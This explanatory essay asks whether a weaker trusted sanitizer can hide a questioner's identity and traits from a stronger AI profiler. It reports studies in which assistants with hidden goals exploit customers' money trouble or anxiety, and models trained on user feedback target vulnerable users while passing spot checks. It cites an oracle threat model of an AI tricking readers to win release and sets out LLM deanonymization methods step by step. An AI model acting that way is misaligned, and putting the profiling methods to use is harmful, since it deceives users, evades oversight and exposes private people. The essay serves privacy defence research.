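# Can a weaker trusted sanitizer hide a questioner from a stronger profiling model?

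## The questioner, the sanitizer and the stronger model

A question sanitizer is a program that rewrites a person's question before a more powerful AI model reads it, so that the model can answer without learning much about the person. The questioner writes in their own words, and the sanitizer, a smaller program that they trust, rewrites the question. The stronger model receives only the rewritten text and answers it. To the questioner, this model is also a profiler, because it could use the text to infer facts about them, even if nobody intends it to.

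Suppose someone types, "Cheers, my mum's just gone on warfarin after her op and I'm bricking it. Can she still have grapefruit of a morning? I'm on nights so can't ring the surgery." Warfarin is a drug that slows blood clotting, and some foods and medicines alter its effect. The medical question needs about a dozen words, and the rest of the message suggests that the questioner is British, works nights, has a mother who has just had an operation, and is frightened ("bricking it" is British slang for being scared). A sanitizer might send on only "Can a patient who has recently started warfarin eat grapefruit?" and pass the answer back.

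Engineers already build systems like this, mostly to keep private business from cloud companies. *Ask Without Telling* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes one in which a small language model on the user's own device rewrites a task, a large cloud model solves the rewritten version, and the small model translates the solution back. In the paper's main example, a health authority has to divide scarce medical supplies among hospitals. The small model rewrites this as a problem of dividing computer chips among training jobs, and keeps the information needed to translate the answer back on the device. In a test on 100 tasks, the cloud model still guessed the real purpose on its first attempt 93 to 99 percent of the time when names and numbers were blanked out. Recasting the tasks cut that to nearly zero. But this method requires a task whose mathematical structure stays the same when the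 subject changes. The grapefruit question has no such structure, and an answer about a different drug would be useless.

In the design of *Need to Know* (2026), the trusted side also combines the outside model's response with the original question. The answer the questioner reads can then reflect details that the profiler never received, such as the recent operation.

### Why hide the person at all

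The worry behind the sanitizer is older than chatbots. *Thinking inside the box* (2012) defines an oracle as an AI that does nothing in the world except answer questions. Such an AI can still affect the world, because people act on its answers. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) assume a worst case in which the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, values its own release above any other reward, and has at least one possible answer that would get it released, perhaps by tricking or bribing the reader. Their remedies apply to the answer. One oracle answers as if nobody will read it, and another must choose from a restricted list.

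A sanitizer acts on the question instead. The answer that would sway a reader depends partly on who the reader is, so a frightened relative and a hospital pharmacist would be swayed by different answers. An oracle that knows nothing about the reader has to rely on answers that would sway almost anybody, and a sanitizer does not prevent that. The oracle setting is also more hostile than the one most privacy engineers plan for. *LLM-Redactor* (2026), which tests eight ways of cleaning up requests to cloud models, assumes a vendor that is curious but does not single out the user, whereas an oracle that tailors its answers singles out every user.

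Knowing the person helps a political persuader less than many people fear. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) had 19 models argue with 76,977 British adults about 707 political issues. Without personal information, a conversation moved opinions by 8.5 points on a 100-point scale. Giving the model information about the person, through prompts or training, added 0.43 points on average, and no method added more than one point. Telling the model to supply facts and evidence did more, adding 2.29 points over a basic instruction to persuade.

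Models do seem to exploit people's weaknesses. In *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) had 15 models act as customer assistants with a hidden commercial goal, which was always to push the option the model did not recommend without that goal. Twelve of them used a customer's distress or money trouble to do so. When an airline customer needed cash, one model began with "Considering how tight things are right now" and then argued for a 150-dollar voucher over a 420-dollar refund.

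To isolate the effect, the researchers paired each message with a control that differed by one sentence, such as "Money is not an issue for me right now." Across the nine open-source models, with the goal stated plainly in the hidden instructions, mentioning money trouble raised exploitation by 10.4 percentage points relative to the controls, and mentioning anxiety raised it by 6.7. Admitting to poor understanding lowered it by 3.4 points, and having nobody to talk to made no difference, so a designer can't just guess which disclosures are dangerous. Jiang and colleagues counted what the assistants wrote and did not measure whether real customers gave in.

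In those tests a business supplied the goal, but a goal can also come from training. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) describes models trained to win users' approval. Even when only 2 percent of simulated users would reward harmful replies, a model learned to recognize those users from their earlier messages and behaved well with everyone else, so a spot check on typical users would have found nothing wrong.

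The one striking result on real people comes from a small study, *Sensed but Not Told* (Wei, Qu and colleagues, 2026), in which a chatbot argued against the opinions of 24 participants wearing virtual-reality headsets. Participants rated the chatbot 1.42 points more persuasive on a seven-point scale when it secretly had access to their heart rate and pupil size. But in those conversations the chatbot also had instructions to infer the person's state and adapt to it, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the data from that of the instructions. Rewriting a person's text also would not stop a sensor from measuring their heart rate.

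This evidence makes a better case for hiding fear and need than for hiding age or politics. But it comes from today's models, and Armstrong and O'Rourke had something far more capable in mind.

### Why the sanitizer is the weaker program

Someone who had a trusted program as good as the profiler would ask it about the grapefruit directly. The arrangement exists because people have the least reason, so far, to trust the most capable models. These models are new, they usually run on somebody else's machines, and if they did steer their users, the steering would be the hardest to notice. Using one as the sanitizer would mean sending it the raw question, which the arrangement is meant to avoid. Using another company's best model would expose the raw question to that model instead.

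So the sanitizer has to be simpler, such as a small model on the questioner's own laptop or a set of fixed rules. It has to remove clues about the questioner that the profiler may be better at detecting. For example, a stronger model might infer where the questioner grew up from the phrase "of a morning", which a small model might treat only as a time of day.

European privacy regulators have run into the same difficulty. According to the European Data Protection Board's draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), data can be anonymous for one party and not for another. The board cites a case about a press release in which the EU's Court of Justice held that the test had to account for investigative journalists, who were among the intended readers and have better research skills than the average person. By that logic, sanitized text should be tested against the profiler, and the sanitizer's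 own failure to recognize anybody in it proves little.

### Three things to hide

Hiding the questioner can mean preventing the profiler from identifying who wrote a question. It can also mean preventing it from inferring what they are like, for example that they are British, work nights or are frightened. Or it can mean preventing it from linking questions from the same person, such as one on Monday about grapefruit and one on Thursday about carer's leave.

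A sanitizer can succeed at one of these and fail at the others. The airline customer's name didn't matter, because the assistant could still use the customer's money trouble. A question stripped of every trait may still have an e-mail address attached. Linking matters because small disclosures add up. Developers now build assistants that draw on earlier conversations. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) compared such an assistant with one that relied on an intake survey and one with no personalization, in a five-day study of 992 people. Participants with a personalized model sought advice and shared information differently. In Nautilus' *AI Already Knows Us Too Well* (2025), an AI ethicist reports that GPT-4 used only their chat history to produce accurate results for them on several standard personality tests. This is one person's anecdote, but the chat history revealed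 more than a single question about grapefruit could have.

The protections differ too. Deleting names and addresses removes the most obvious clues to identity, but models can identify some authors from writing style alone. Hiding traits requires changing content and tone. Unlinking may require measures other than rewriting, such as separate accounts. *LLM-Redactor* does not try to protect the timing or volume of requests, and it acknowledges that deleting an employer's name is pointless if the vendor already has it from billing.

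The European draft sets three tests that come close to these goals. Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation*
explains that No Record Isolation means no unique combination of attributes points to one individual, No Linkage means no record connects to another about the same individual, and No Inference means the data support no specific and meaningful conclusions about an individual. Under the draft, data that fail a test may still prove anonymous after further analysis. A sanitizer's builder should be stricter than the draft about inference, because a profiler can exploit a questioner's fear without identifying the questioner.

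### Bits, crowds, base rates and usefulness

An anonymity set is the group of people who could equally well have produced what the profiler sees. In a draft glossary of privacy terms for internet engineers, Hansen makes such a group a condition of anonymity. If 4,096 users could equally well have sent the plain warfarin question, the set has 4,096 members. They must be equally likely to have sent it, because if the profiler can be 90 percent sure that one particular user did, the other 4,095 do little to hide that user.

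Each bit of information halves the number of candidates. Suppose one in eight of those 4,096 users works nights. "I'm on nights" then cuts the set to 512 people, which is three halvings, or 3 bits. In general, a cue that a share *p* of the candidates would show is worth log₂(1/*p*) bits. Picking one person out of *N* equally likely people takes log₂ *N* bits, which is 12 for 4,096 users and about 33 for everyone alive. Bits from different cues add up only when the cues are independent. "Mum" and "surgery" (for a doctor's office) both point toward Britain, so together they give fewer bits than the sum of what each gives alone. Armstrong and O'Rourke also measure an oracle's answers in bits, so a choice among 1,024 possible answers carries 10 bits.

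The base rate is how often a profiler could guess right without reading the text. If 70 percent of a service's users are under 40, a profiler that always guesses "under 40" scores 70 percent. A score of 72 percent on sanitized questions would then mean that the profiler had gained almost no information from them.

Utility is how much of a question's meaning and usefulness survives sanitizing. Deleting "warfarin" hides a good deal about the questioner but makes the question unanswerable. *Reversibility-Verified De-identification for Cloud-Local LLM Inference* (2026) gives a harder example, in which a 67-year-old who takes aspirin daily and had a stent fitted three months ago at a named hospital wants advice on exercise. Together those details can single out the patient, but removing them all leaves the cloud model unable to give useful advice.

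A good answer can also depend on the questioner's traits. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) audited six commercial models' answers about quitting smoking. All six named prescription medicines much less often to teenagers than to adults, by 32 to 67 percentage points, and part of that gap is medically appropriate. Five of the six also gave self-described experts fewer facts than novices, which is harder to defend. Hiding age and expertise would remove the sensible tailoring along with the differences that are harder to defend.

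### What models do when they know who is asking

The most direct evidence that current models respond to a questioner's identity comes from Transluce, an AI research organization. In *User awareness in frontier models* (August 2026), Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues created 280 identities in four groups of 70: well-known people in AI, invented people with the same employers, celebrities from outside AI, and synthetic members of the American public. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, already shows the model a logged-in user's e-mail address. The researchers put each identity there and added a memory note with the person's name and occupation.

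Claude then received the same items from each identity. Swapping identities this way can also test a sanitizer. In the four tasks, Claude had to predict its own behavior in ethical dilemmas, estimate its chance of solving very hard exam questions, grade an assistant's replies, and respond to requests that sounded harmful but might be innocent. The right response does not directly depend on who is asking.

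The responses still changed, but very little on average. Claude's stated confidence that it would act as it had just said was 1.4 percentage points lower for well-known AI people than for the general public. Its estimate of solving the hard questions was 1.5 points lower, and its grades were 0.11 lower on a ten-point scale.

The shifts were far bigger for some individuals. For Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character at Anthropic, Claude's confidence in its own behavior fell by 5.0 points, nearly eight standard deviations outside the spread for ordinary users. Claude was also 7.3 points less likely to treat Askell's borderline requests as suspicious, but 14 points more likely to treat the linguist Emily Bender's that way. The effect also depended on the exact string, since Askell's published e-mail address lowered suspicion by 11 points and one the researchers had constructed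 lowered it by only 3.3.

Zhong and colleagues repeated the self-prediction and grading tasks on 24 models from six families, using Askell's identity and four controls. Stated confidence fell in 22 of the 24 models, and the fall was statistically significant in 16. Grades fell in 21 or 22, depending on how the researchers presented the material. No model shifted significantly the other way. The names that produce the largest shifts vary between models. In a full run on the Chinese model GLM-5.2, the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky produced the largest shift and Askell ranked 45th.

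Reading the models' reasoning would seldom have revealed any of this. In the main Claude runs, the user's identity came up in the reasoning in 118 of the 14,066 trials that the researchers checked, or 0.84 percent, although they could see only summaries of Claude's reasoning. The rate was much higher in some older models, such as GLM-4.6, where it was 64 percent. It is below 3 percent in the latest GPT and Claude models but 63 percent in Gemini 3.5 Flash. An auditor who relies on the reasoning to tell whether a model has recognized someone will therefore miss most cases in some of the most widely used models.

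These results are only mildly alarming for the night worker with the grapefruit question. The big shifts occurred for a few people whom the models had learned about in training, and celebrities from outside AI barely changed Claude's confidence. The researchers found no obvious harm in the behavior they measured, but they did not test whether a model would try to steer anybody. They also gave the model each person's name or e-mail address, so it never had to infer who was asking from the wording of a question, which is all that a profiler behind a sanitizer would have.

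## What a question gives away about the person asking

To work out what a sanitizer has to remove, a builder can read the question five times and look for a different kind of cue each time. The easiest to spot are the facts that the questioner states outright. After those come facts that follow from the situation, then dialect and style, then the choice of topic. The last reading covers everything the same person has asked, because some patterns don't exist in any single question. Here is the grapefruit message, read this way:

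| What to look for | In the message | What a profiler could infer |
|---|---|---|
| Stated facts | "my mum's just gone on warfarin", "after her op", "I'm on nights", "bricking it" | Has a mother who has just had surgery, works nights, is frightened |
| Facts implied by context | A mother on a drug mostly given to older people; a question about her breakfast; no way to ring the doctor | Probably middle-aged, helps look after her, has no medical training, may have to rely on the answer |
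| Dialect and style | "Cheers", "mum", "op", "of a morning", "ring", "surgery"; correct apostrophes in a casual message | British, perhaps from a particular region, comfortable with writing |
| Choice of topic | Warfarin together with grapefruit | Knows somebody on the drug, and has already heard that grapefruit can be a problem |
| Patterns across questions | Messages that arrive at 4 a.m.; Thursday's question about carer's leave | Has a job with regular night shifts, and the mother still needs help |

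Any of these inferences could be wrong, but a cue still helps the profiling model if it makes some questioners more likely than others. The builder should note beside each cue roughly how many bits it reveals about the questioner, which depends on who else might be asking. "Mum" reveals little on a British health service's website but a good deal on an American one.

Cutting the message down to the plain question about warfarin and grapefruit removes nearly everything in the first three rows, but the topic stays because the answer depends on it. Two plain questions from the same account also still form a pattern.

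Strong models combine cues from several rows. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) describes how Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, correctly named the author of a review in *Nature Sustainability* with 27 percent confidence. The model's explanation cited the reviewer's self-description as a wellbeing researcher, a specialist's view of how income and wellbeing move together over the long run, and British spelling with slightly foreign syntax. According to that explanation, the specialty left only a few candidates, and the spelling and phrasing ruled out most of them.

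### Naming a writer from a few paragraphs

In April 2026 the journalist Kelsey Piper gave three chatbots 125 words of an unpublished column about political television and asked who had written it. Claude Opus 4.7 named Piper, ChatGPT guessed the columnist Matt Yglesias, and Gemini guessed the blogger Scott Alexander. Piper had switched off Claude's memory, and a friend got the same result on another computer, according to The Argument's *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again*. Claude also identified Piper as the author of a school progress report, a film review and a college application essay from 15 years earlier. It needed about 500 words to identify Piper from a fantasy novel.

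Claude did not identify friends of Piper's who publish little under their own names. But when Piper gave it one friend's messages from a private chat channel, it guessed two other members of the channel, both close friends of the writer. Piper thinks people pick up habits of style from those around them, so a text can reveal the writer's social circle without revealing their name. A commenter on the article suggested instead that Claude may simply try Piper's name early, since Piper was one of the two people it guessed and is known for playing this guessing game with chatbots.

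Piper also found that the models' explanations were often nonsense. ChatGPT's explanation for the college essay was that it had recognized a future explainer of complex policy. A builder therefore can't rely on a profiler's explanations, including the tidy one for the *Nature Sustainability* review, to learn which cues it used.

Unlike Piper, Olli Järviniemi gives counts in *A case study on truesight capabilities of Claude Opus 4.7*. Järviniemi is a Finnish researcher with a doctorate in number theory who posts on LessWrong, a forum where many people discuss AI safety. In the main trial, Opus 4.7 received two short chat messages that Järviniemi had translated from Finnish into English. It gave the right name in 12 of 30 runs, "Oliver Järviniemi" in one, and Kaj Sotala, another Finn on the same forum, in the other 17. With only the first message, in the original Finnish, it gave either version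 of Järviniemi's name in 4 of 30 runs.

The writer was still recognizable after translation replaced every word. The topic probably explains much of this, since both messages were about this experiment and one mentioned Finns. In another trial, style seems to have mattered more. Järviniemi kept cutting the end off a 500-word English text on the philosophy of science until Opus 4.7 stopped recognizing its author. Correct identifications fell from 6 in 12 to none after Järviniemi cut an oddly built sentence that admits to being anxious about what other people would dismiss.

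The comparison with the previous model, Opus 4.6, matters most for a sanitizer. Opus 4.6 did about as well on the two translated messages, with 3 hits in 6 runs. But it had none in 6 on the philosophy text, while Opus 4.7 consistently recognized the full text. The same happened with a 500-word text about a bot for a card game. On a 300-word proof in Finnish, Opus 4.6 scored 1 in 6 and Opus 4.7 scored 5 in 6. The samples are tiny, but the longer texts seem to have contained cues that Opus 4.7 could use and Opus 4.6 mostly could not. Someone who had tested those texts only on Opus 4.6 would have judged them safe.

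Other people ran similar trials. The columnist Megan McArdle found that Claude needed 1,132 words of an unpublished science fiction novel to identify its author, according to FlowingData's *Writing style as your digital fingerprint* (2026). In *Claude knows who you are*, Stevens, a self-described minor internet personality, reports that Opus 4.7 reliably identified Stevens from a new description of a move in jiu-jitsu, a sport Stevens had hardly ever mentioned online. But the prompt told Claude that it had already identified this writer in earlier tests, which encouraged it to guess. *Claude doesn't know who you are* reports that the next version, Opus 4.8, mostly refused to guess and was wrong when it did.

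These trials were informal, and nearly everyone in them had years of writing online. Many also belonged to a circle whose members the model seems inclined to guess anyway. When Järviniemi gave Opus 4.7 a single bland sentence about a conversation with a parent and insisted on a name, its most common answer was Scott Alexander. A model with that habit will sometimes name people on LessWrong correctly without having detected much in their text.

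### Thousands of texts instead of one

Desai and colleagues ran the test at scale, giving each model one text, with no web access and no list of possible authors, and asking who wrote it. They used the companies' APIs where it mattered, because in an early run Claude Code had picked up the account holder's e-mail address and quoted it.

The largest collection contained 15,136 anonymous reviews that 3,342 researchers wrote for a machine-learning conference in 2020. Nobody had ever published the reviews or the reviewers' names, so no model could have memorized who wrote what. Fable 5.2 named the right reviewer for 55 percent of the reviews, Anthropic's Opus 5.5 for 49 percent, Google's Gemini 4 Argon for 38 percent, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol for 22 percent and the open-weight DeepSeek V4.1 Flash for 5 percent. Picking at random from the list of reviewers would be right about 0.03 percent of the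 time.

Pseudonyms gave some protection on Reddit, where Fable 5.2 identified the username behind 31 percent of 1,258 recent comments. Opus 5.5, which is less than two months older, identified 17 percent. Fable 5.2's rate was 69 percent for people who had posted more than 500 times in the same forum over the past year, 13 percent for those with 1 to 50 posts, and 2 percent for those with none.

A model's ability to identify a person depends on how much of their writing it has seen. Desai and colleagues asked each model to rate its familiarity with a name from 0 to 3, and this crude rating predicted successful identification better than the number of posts did. Fable 5.2 identified the reviewer in none of the conference reviews by people it rated 0, and in 76 percent of those by people it rated 3. A questioner can therefore get a rough idea of their own exposure by asking the model about their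 name from an account not connected to them.

However, letting Fable 5.2 reason for as long as possible raised its hit rate from 8 to 38 percent on Reddit accounts it had little familiarity with. Its reported confidence also indicates fairly well when it has succeeded. When that confidence was 25 percent or more, the model was right 87 percent of the time.

In one experiment, researchers separated the topic from the rest of the text by giving Opus 5.5 only five keywords for each of 34 recent papers on language technology and asking for two people who work on that problem. It named one of the paper's authors for 12 percent of the papers. This rose to 53 percent with the title and abstract, and to 76 percent when it read the full text and had to say who wrote it. A narrow research topic alone can therefore be nearly enough to identify someone, but a question about warfarin and grapefruit isn't,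 because so many people could ask it.

The grapefruit message is only 30 words long, which also helps hide the questioner. Fable 5.2 identified who wrote 14 percent of short stories under 500 words and 43 percent of those over 4,000. Opus 5.5 failed on all 91 stories by writers unfamiliar to it. If the night worker has never published anything, even the best current model is very unlikely to produce their name from that message alone.

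### Looking the writer up

A profiler that doesn't recognize a writer may still be able to search for them. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, built an attack that does this in four steps:

1. A language model reads everything a person has posted under a pseudonym and extracts what could identify them, such as their job, city, interests and habits of writing.
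2. The attack converts this summary into an embedding, a list of numbers that comes out similar for similar texts, and searches a database for the profiles with the closest numbers.
3. A stronger model compares the best candidates in detail and picks one, or none.
4. The attack scores each match for confidence, so that the attacker can discard the doubtful ones.

Precision and recall measure how well the attack works. Precision is the share of the attack's guesses that are right, and recall is the share of findable people it correctly finds. An attacker can usually raise precision by guessing less often, but this lowers recall.

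The researchers needed people whose identities they knew, so they began with 987 LinkedIn profiles whose owners had openly linked them to accounts on Hacker News, a technology forum. They stripped names and links from the accounts and mixed them with other accounts. At 90 percent precision, the attack found 68 percent of the matches among 1,000 candidates and 55 percent among 89,000. An older method, designed to match people by their film ratings, found 0.1 percent in the full pool. Searching by embedding without the reasoning step found 26 percent.

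A second dataset split the film discussions of each of 9,781 Reddit users in two, separating posts in the main film forum from posts in smaller ones. The attack used only opinions about films. It matched 3 percent of users who had mentioned one film on both sides and 48 percent of those who had mentioned ten or more, again at 90 percent precision. A third dataset split people's Reddit histories by date, with a year's gap between the halves. The attack matched the two halves for about a third of 5,000 users, searching among 10,000 candidates, at 99 percent precision.

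This applies to the last row of the table. A searcher could learn very little from the grapefruit question alone, but a year of questions from one account, each harmless by itself, could together reveal as much as the ten films. Rewording the questions would not help much, because the attack relies mainly on what people say, much less on how they say it.

Lermen and colleagues also gave an AI agent access to the open web, at a cost of one to four dollars per person. It correctly identified 226 of 338 Hacker News users and made 25 wrong guesses. They then tried it on people who had not linked their accounts to anything. Anthropic had published 125 partly redacted transcripts of an AI interviewer asking scientists how they use AI in their work. The agent tried to identify the 33 who had talked about their past research and proposed 11 names. After checking by hand, the researchers judged that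 nine were correct and that two conflicted with details in the transcripts. They had no confirmed identities to check against, so nine is an estimate. The transcripts resemble a questioner's chat history more closely than the forum posts do, but scientists are unusually easy to look up because they publish their projects.

The recall figures are probably too high for ordinary users, as the researchers acknowledge, since people who link their accounts openly are less careful than people who are hiding. In most of these tests every person also had a match waiting to be found. In reality most will not, and each of them is a chance for a false match. If a share π of the profiles have a match, then

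precision = πR / (πR + πW + (1 − π)F)

where R is recall, W is the share of matchable people who get a wrong name, and F is the share of unmatchable people who get any name at all. When π is small, even a tiny F ruins precision.

Lermen and colleagues estimate that the attack would still find 9 percent of matchable people at 90 percent precision if only one profile in 10,000 had a match. By the formula, F would then have to be at most about one in a million. They tested 5,000 unmatchable profiles, far too few to measure a rate that low, so the estimate must rest on seeing no false matches at that threshold. It may be right, but it is much weaker evidence than the results on the LinkedIn profiles.

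### Traits, moods and weaknesses

To exploit a questioner, an assistant would need to know what frightens them, and perhaps their age, their job and how easily they worry. Models can infer some of this from ordinary chats, but the results vary a lot.

*Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (Zaman and Garimella, 2026) is the best test on real conversations. 1,057 people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan donated their complete ChatGPT histories and gave their age group, gender and country. About a third of the 1.24 million messages contained personal information. The researchers used a model to remove every message in which people explicitly described themselves, for example by age or family role. They then had Llama 3.3, an open-weight model from 2024, guess each person's age group, gender and country from the remaining messages.

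Llama achieved a weighted F1 score of 0.86 when guessing country, 0.76 for gender and 0.51 for age group. Weighted F1 runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when a guesser finds the members of each group without mislabeling others. All three scores are well above those for always naming the largest group, which for country would mean always answering "India" and scoring about 0.26. The first 5 percent of a person's history already contained most of the signal for country and gender.

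The country score is less alarming than it sounds because people wrote in several languages, and a history in Portuguese points to Brazil without any subtle inference. The model's mistakes are more useful for understanding how it works. It took technical subjects as a sign of a man and fluent English as a sign of an American, so it labeled half of the women as men and about half of the Pakistanis as some other nationality, often American or British. It also got nobody over 45 right. People who fit the stereotype lose their privacy, and the rest get answers suited to somebody else. A stronger profiler would presumably make fewer of these mistakes.

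People often mention their weaknesses outright, so a profiler doesn't have to infer them. Zaman and Hoque (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, found personal health information in 21 percent of 179,057 ChatGPT conversations from the same four countries. They also found that ChatGPT had written more than 95 percent of the notes it keeps about users between conversations without being asked, and that it tended to record passing symptoms as permanent diagnoses. After one night of panic about warfarin, it might note that the user has an anxiety disorder, and that note would affect later answers.

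Personality is harder to infer. *Can LLMs Assess Personality?* (2026) compared the scores a model inferred from a guided chat with those from a standard 50-item questionnaire on five traits, including neuroticism (the tendency to worry). The correlations ranged from 0.38 to 0.58, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect match. An earlier study that used only Facebook posts found correlations of 0.29 to 0.33.

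If the profiler only had to say whether someone is above or below average on a trait, random guessing would be right half the time. Assuming the scores follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.30 raises that to about 60 percent, and one of 0.58 to about 70 percent. The higher correlation came from a conversation designed to bring out personality, in which the model could ask follow-up questions. One message about grapefruit would reveal less, although a chatbot could also ask follow-up questions.

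People can try to hide their personality without software. In 2020, Völkel and colleagues had participants try this with a chatbot that scored their personality as they talked. The participants shifted their scores somewhat but found the effort too tiring for everyday use.

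## Must a sanitizer detect every cue the stronger model can use?

A builder can list the cues in a question and remove them, but a stronger model may use cues that are missing from the list. This suggests an argument that a weaker sanitizer can never do its job:

1. A sanitizer removes only the cues it detects.
2. A stronger model can use cues that a weaker one cannot detect.
3. So some usable cues always remain in the sanitized question.

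Some people who build sanitizers accept something close to this. In *Language Models are Advanced Anonymizers*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2024) describe a method in which one language model guesses the writer's traits and another edits the text to defeat those guesses. They write that the method is "naturally bounded by the strength of the feedback adversary", the model that does the guessing, and guarantees nothing against a more capable one.

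Even if both premises are true, "always" is too strong. A stronger model may be able to use some hidden cues, but not every question has to contain one. "What is the boiling point of water?" may have none. A more careful conclusion is that the builder can't tell whether any cues remain, which is still a problem for anyone relying on the sanitizer.

### Cues too faint to notice

A stronger model may know more than the sanitizer. Staab and colleagues give the example of an online commenter who finds "this left shark thing" hilarious and remembers walking over to see it live after final exams. The comment names no place, so a tool that masks place names leaves it unchanged. But a model that connects the left shark with the 2015 Super Bowl halftime show can work out that the commenter lived in Glendale, Arizona.

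A better-informed detector would catch that cue. Faint cues are harder to handle because a profiler can combine many of them. Suppose a person's writing has forty independent features, each 1.2 times as common in their messages as in other people's. A message containing all forty multiplies the odds that this person wrote it by 1.2⁴⁰, or about 1,470 (log₂ 1.2 ≈ 0.26 bits per feature, 10.5 bits in total). Among 4,096 equally likely users, that raises the probability for the right person from 1 in 4,096 to about 26 percent. Sixty such features would raise it to 93 percent.

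None of these features looks revealing on its own. If only two people could have written the message, one feature would move the probability from 50 percent to 54.5 percent. The statistician I. J. Good thought that a shift from 50 percent to about 56 percent was roughly the smallest that people could judge. Each of the forty features falls just short of that, so an editor who checked them one at a time would have no reason to change any of them.

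Real writing is harder to profile. If the forty features were ten habits that each showed up in four ways, the multiplier would be about 6. If ten of the forty instead counted against the right person by the same factor, it would be 38. The profiler also needs enough of the person's writing to know how common each feature is, and a 30-word message has little room for forty independent habits.

But scholars have identified authors this way for decades. Alexander Hamilton and James Madison both claimed twelve of the *Federalist Papers*, essays from 1787 and 1788 explaining the new US constitution. In 1963 the statisticians Mosteller and Wallace started with 176 words that have little to do with any topic, picked out those the two men used at different rates, and combined the rates into a single statistic, which pointed to Madison for all twelve essays. *Higher Criticism for Discriminating Word-Frequency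 Tables and Authorship Attribution* (Kipnis, 2019) revisits the case with a more automatic method and notes that "no single word serves as a decisive discriminating feature". The words that mattered most in its tests were those each author used at a steady rate from text to text, so a change of subject would not have hidden the author. However, the essays average about 2,000 words, and there were only two candidates.

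Sometimes even a perfect detector could not identify which features are revealing. Donoho and Jin (2014), in *Higher Criticism for Large-Scale Inference, Especially for Rare and Weak Effects*, simulated a million measurements, of which about a thousand were raised by two standard deviations. Their statistic compares the number of extreme measurements with the number expected by chance, and it clearly distinguished these data from pure noise. But picking every measurement more than two standard deviations above average would catch about 500 of the thousand raised ones, along with some 22,700 that were high by chance.

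Geneticists face the same problem when many genes each have a tiny effect on a disease. *Detection boundary and Higher Criticism approach for rare and weak genetic effects* (2014) explains that when effects are this weak, any procedure for identifying them makes about as many mistakes as there are real effects. Geneticists can still combine the effects to classify people.

These are idealized models of measurements, and nobody has shown that a chat message behaves like them. If it does, a sanitizer that edits one cue at a time could fail even if it were as capable as the profiler, because the profiler needs only the combined evidence from all the cues.

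### Information that only some readers can use

Whether a text "contains" information about someone depends partly on who is reading it. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, turn this into a measurement. They start with a class of predictors, *V*, which stands for everything that a particular kind of reader can compute. They then ask how much the best predictor in the class gains from seeing the text. For a trait *T* and a question *X*,

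I_V(X → T) = H_V(T) − H_V(T | X)

Here H_V(T | X) is the smallest average surprise any predictor in *V* can achieve after reading the question, and H_V(T) is the smallest without reading it. A predictor's surprise is −log₂ of the probability it gave to the right answer. If *V* includes every possible predictor, the difference H_V(T) − H_V(T | X) is Shannon's mutual information, I(X; T).

An invented case shows how far two readers can differ. Half of all questioners open with "Cheers", half write "mum" instead of "mother", and the two habits are independent. The people who work nights are those who do both or neither:

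| Opens with "Cheers" | Writes "mum" | Works nights |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Yes | No | No |
| No | Yes | No |
| No | No | Yes |

A weak reader that can look at only one of the two words has 0 bits of usable information. Half of the people who write "Cheers" work nights, as do half of those who don't write it, and the same is true of "mum". A reader that can compare the two words is right every time, so it has the full 1 bit.

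Xu and colleagues use encryption as their example. An encrypted message contains as much Shannon information about its subject as the original, because unlimited computing power could decrypt it, but a reader who can't decrypt it can use almost none of that information. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) develops the idea by separating what an observer with limited computing time sees as structure from what looks random to it.

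Processing a text can therefore increase the information a given reader can use, as decryption does. *Data Checklist* (2024) points out that this makes existing information easier to use but creates none. A careless sanitizer could do the same for a profiler by replacing "the surgery" with a tag such as "[UK doctor's office]". Even a profiler that knew no British slang could then tell that the questioner lived in the UK.

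A builder can estimate usable information for any class of predictors they can train, but they can't train predictors in the profiler's class. In the invented case, a builder who tested with the one-word reader would measure 0 bits of usable information and declare the text safe.

### A trait that seemed to be gone

Elazar and Goldberg demonstrated a related failure with real text in their 2018 paper, *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*. They used a small neural network, called an encoder, to turn tweets into lists of numbers. One classifier used the numbers to predict whether a tweet was positive or negative. A second used them to predict the writer's race, with dialect as a stand-in. The researchers trained the encoder to make the first classifier accurate and the second inaccurate.

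The training seemed to work, since the race classifier fell to 49.0 percent accuracy on data where guessing gives 50. But when the researchers trained a fresh classifier on the finished encoder's output, it reached 56.0 percent. It had the same design as the defeated classifier, and the researchers trained and tested it on the same tweets. On tweets the encoder had not trained on, a fresh classifier reached 59.7 percent. In three other experiments, on race, gender and age, fresh classifiers scored between 57.3 and 63.1 percent when the classifiers used in training were near chance.

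The training did remove part of the signal, since a classifier scored 64.5 percent when the encoder was trained without an opponent. Training against five opponents at once lowered the fresh classifier's score to 54.8 percent. With ten, the encoder could no longer learn its main task.

The fresh classifier was no stronger than the one it replaced, so results like this don't prove that a stronger reader beats a weaker one, though people sometimes cite them as proof. Its advantage was being trained after the encoder had stopped changing. Elazar and Goldberg also suspected that rare words played a part, because they appeared too seldom in training for the encoder to learn to hide them. The tweets that fresh classifiers consistently got right did contain rarer words than the tweets they disagreed on.

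The 2018 networks were tiny by today's standards, and they produced numbers, whereas a sanitizer produces text. But the problem persists in newer work. *Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability* (2026) reports that a simple classifier still recovers considerable information about traits after this kind of training. Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026), in *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?*, found that most well-known methods fail to remove demographic information accurately.

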